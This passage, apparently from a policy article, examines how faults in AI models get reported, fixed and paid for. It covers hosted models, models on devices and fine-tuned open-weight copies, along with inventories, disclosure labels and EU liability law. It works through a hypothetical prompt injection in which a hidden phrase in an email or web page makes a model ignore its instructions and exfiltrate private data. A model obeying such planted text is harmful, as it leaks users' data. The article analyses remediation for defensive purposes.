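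Providers of open-source models don't have to write documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, unless it is among the most capable. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption applies only if the licence is really free, so it is narrower than people often assume. Sharma notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 makes large hosting businesses negotiate a separate agreement, and under the guidelines a condition like that would probably disqualify it. When a model does qualify, its provider doesn't have to write the documentation that a company building on it would want when something goes wrong.

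### One fault, three repairs

Suppose a researcher discovers that a phrase hidden in an email or web page makes a model ignore its instructions and send out any private data it can access. What happens next depends on where the model runs.

| Step | Hosted model | Model updated by a vendor on devices | Copies altered by 300 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the fault | The provider, which can search its logs for attacks | The vendor, which normally can't see requests made on the device | The original developer, if somebody tells it; a firm only if it hears the news and knows which model it has |
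| Stopping the danger | The provider blocks the phrase for everyone, possibly the same day | The vendor turns the function off or deletes the model | Each firm separately |
| Repairing the model | The provider retrains one model | The vendor retrains it and sends out new weights | The developer can repair the original; each firm has to redo its own changes |
| Checking the result | The provider tests one model | The vendor can count updated devices | Nobody has a list of the copies |

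Businesses that build on a hosted model may receive a fix without ever learning of the fault. If the model is among the most capable, European law requires its provider to deal with the fault and to report any serious incident. If personal data has leaked, the business whose customers are affected normally has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, so the provider has to tell the business promptly.

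If a model on people's own devices is faulty, the vendor's update can reach nearly everyone, but some computers will miss it. According to Microsoft's *KB5124880*, a notice for one Phi Silica update, a computer must already have the latest general Windows update to receive it. A school that has put off its Windows updates therefore keeps the faulty model. Google can withdraw Chrome's model before a repair is ready, but any program that relies on the model would stop working.

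Since 11 September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers of browsers and operating systems to report flaws under active attack within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also supply security updates. The user has no legal duty and little to do except leave updates on.

Central control can also spread a fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

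Altered copies are the difficult case, partly because fine-tuning changes the weights throughout a model, so the developer can't send a small patch that fits every version. When the developer publishes repaired weights, a firm can try adding its earlier changes to them, but it can't assume that either the repair or its own customisation will survive. It is safer to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired weights and test everything again. Meanwhile the firm can filter the phrase out of incoming text, which helps until an attacker rewords it.

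Suppose, with invented numbers, that 240 of the 300 firms hear of the fault, half of those (120) can tell they run the model, and three quarters of those (90) finish the repair within six months. The other 210 copies would still be faulty.

Most of the legal duty falls on firms that may not know they have a problem. Under European data protection law, each firm must keep personal data secure, whichever model it uses. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell the component's maintainer. A developer that gives its model away has no matching duty to warn the other firms that use it, and usually couldn't, because it doesn't know who they are.

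### Labels and lists

The Trump administration is considering a disclosure rule that would require Airbnb to say on its website that it uses Qwen. Moolenaar supports the idea. Congress has also been advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Customers are unlikely to act on such a notice. In an experiment by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network, and 98 percent missed a clause in its terms that took their first-born child as payment. Journalists and rivals do read notices, so disclosure could still embarrass companies, which Reuters describes as part of the aim. But it would do little to help repair the fault, because a label with the model's country of origin covers hundreds of models without the fault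 and misses American models that have it.

A component inventory is more useful because it records the particular model and version. Experience with ordinary software shows the benefit. In 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a great many programs. One American cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding, and the federal board that reviewed the episode expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more.

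Suppose that inventories raised the share of the 300 firms in the example that can tell they run the faulty model from 50 to 95 percent. Then 228 firms would recognise the problem and 171 would repair it in time, nearly twice as many as before. The other 129 would still be exposed, most of them because they never heard about the fault or were slow to repair it.

An inventory has to be kept up to date to be useful. Gogia, an analyst quoted on longform.social, wants it to cover the base model's origin, later derivatives, datasets and hosting location, and to be updated continuously, because companies alter these systems without a new purchase that would prompt a review. Firms could also leave entries out. Someone with the weights of two models can usually tell whether one descends from the other by comparing them, but a Cursor customer never sees the weights.

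The evidence on how well firms know which AI models they use is limited and mixed. DoorDash could name 25 model families, but its $5,000 cut-off leaves out small experiments, which are easily forgotten. Anysphere's customers didn't know what was inside Composer 2, although Anysphere did. The surprise over Chrome suggests that consumers may not know what AI is in their software either. Asking companies to list their models and then auditing a sample would show how complete the lists are.

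### Who pays

Liability gives a firm a reason to repair its product, and inventories help it do so. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

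The directive largely ties liability to control. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if it could still have sent a security update. This rule fits Chrome and Windows, whose makers keep control of them for years. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. A firm that sells a product containing a free model is also liable for the model's defects.

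Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. It is unclear whether Qwen qualifies, because Alibaba charges nothing for the weights but, according to Sharma, gives them away to draw customers to its cloud. In practice a European victim would sue the firm that sold the product, and that firm would have to try to recover the money in China. That prospect might lead the firm to choose a developer that accepts responsibility for its models, which would change purchasing more than a notice on a website would.

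Liability has large gaps. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but a company whose trade secrets leaked would have to rely on its contracts or other law. Victims also receive compensation only after the harm, and only if they can connect it to a product, which is difficult when no one noticed the AI running.

Some people want less liability for open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for open weights. A safe harbor usually protects people from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. If those conditions required developers to publish warnings and repaired weights promptly, the 300 firms could at least act on them.
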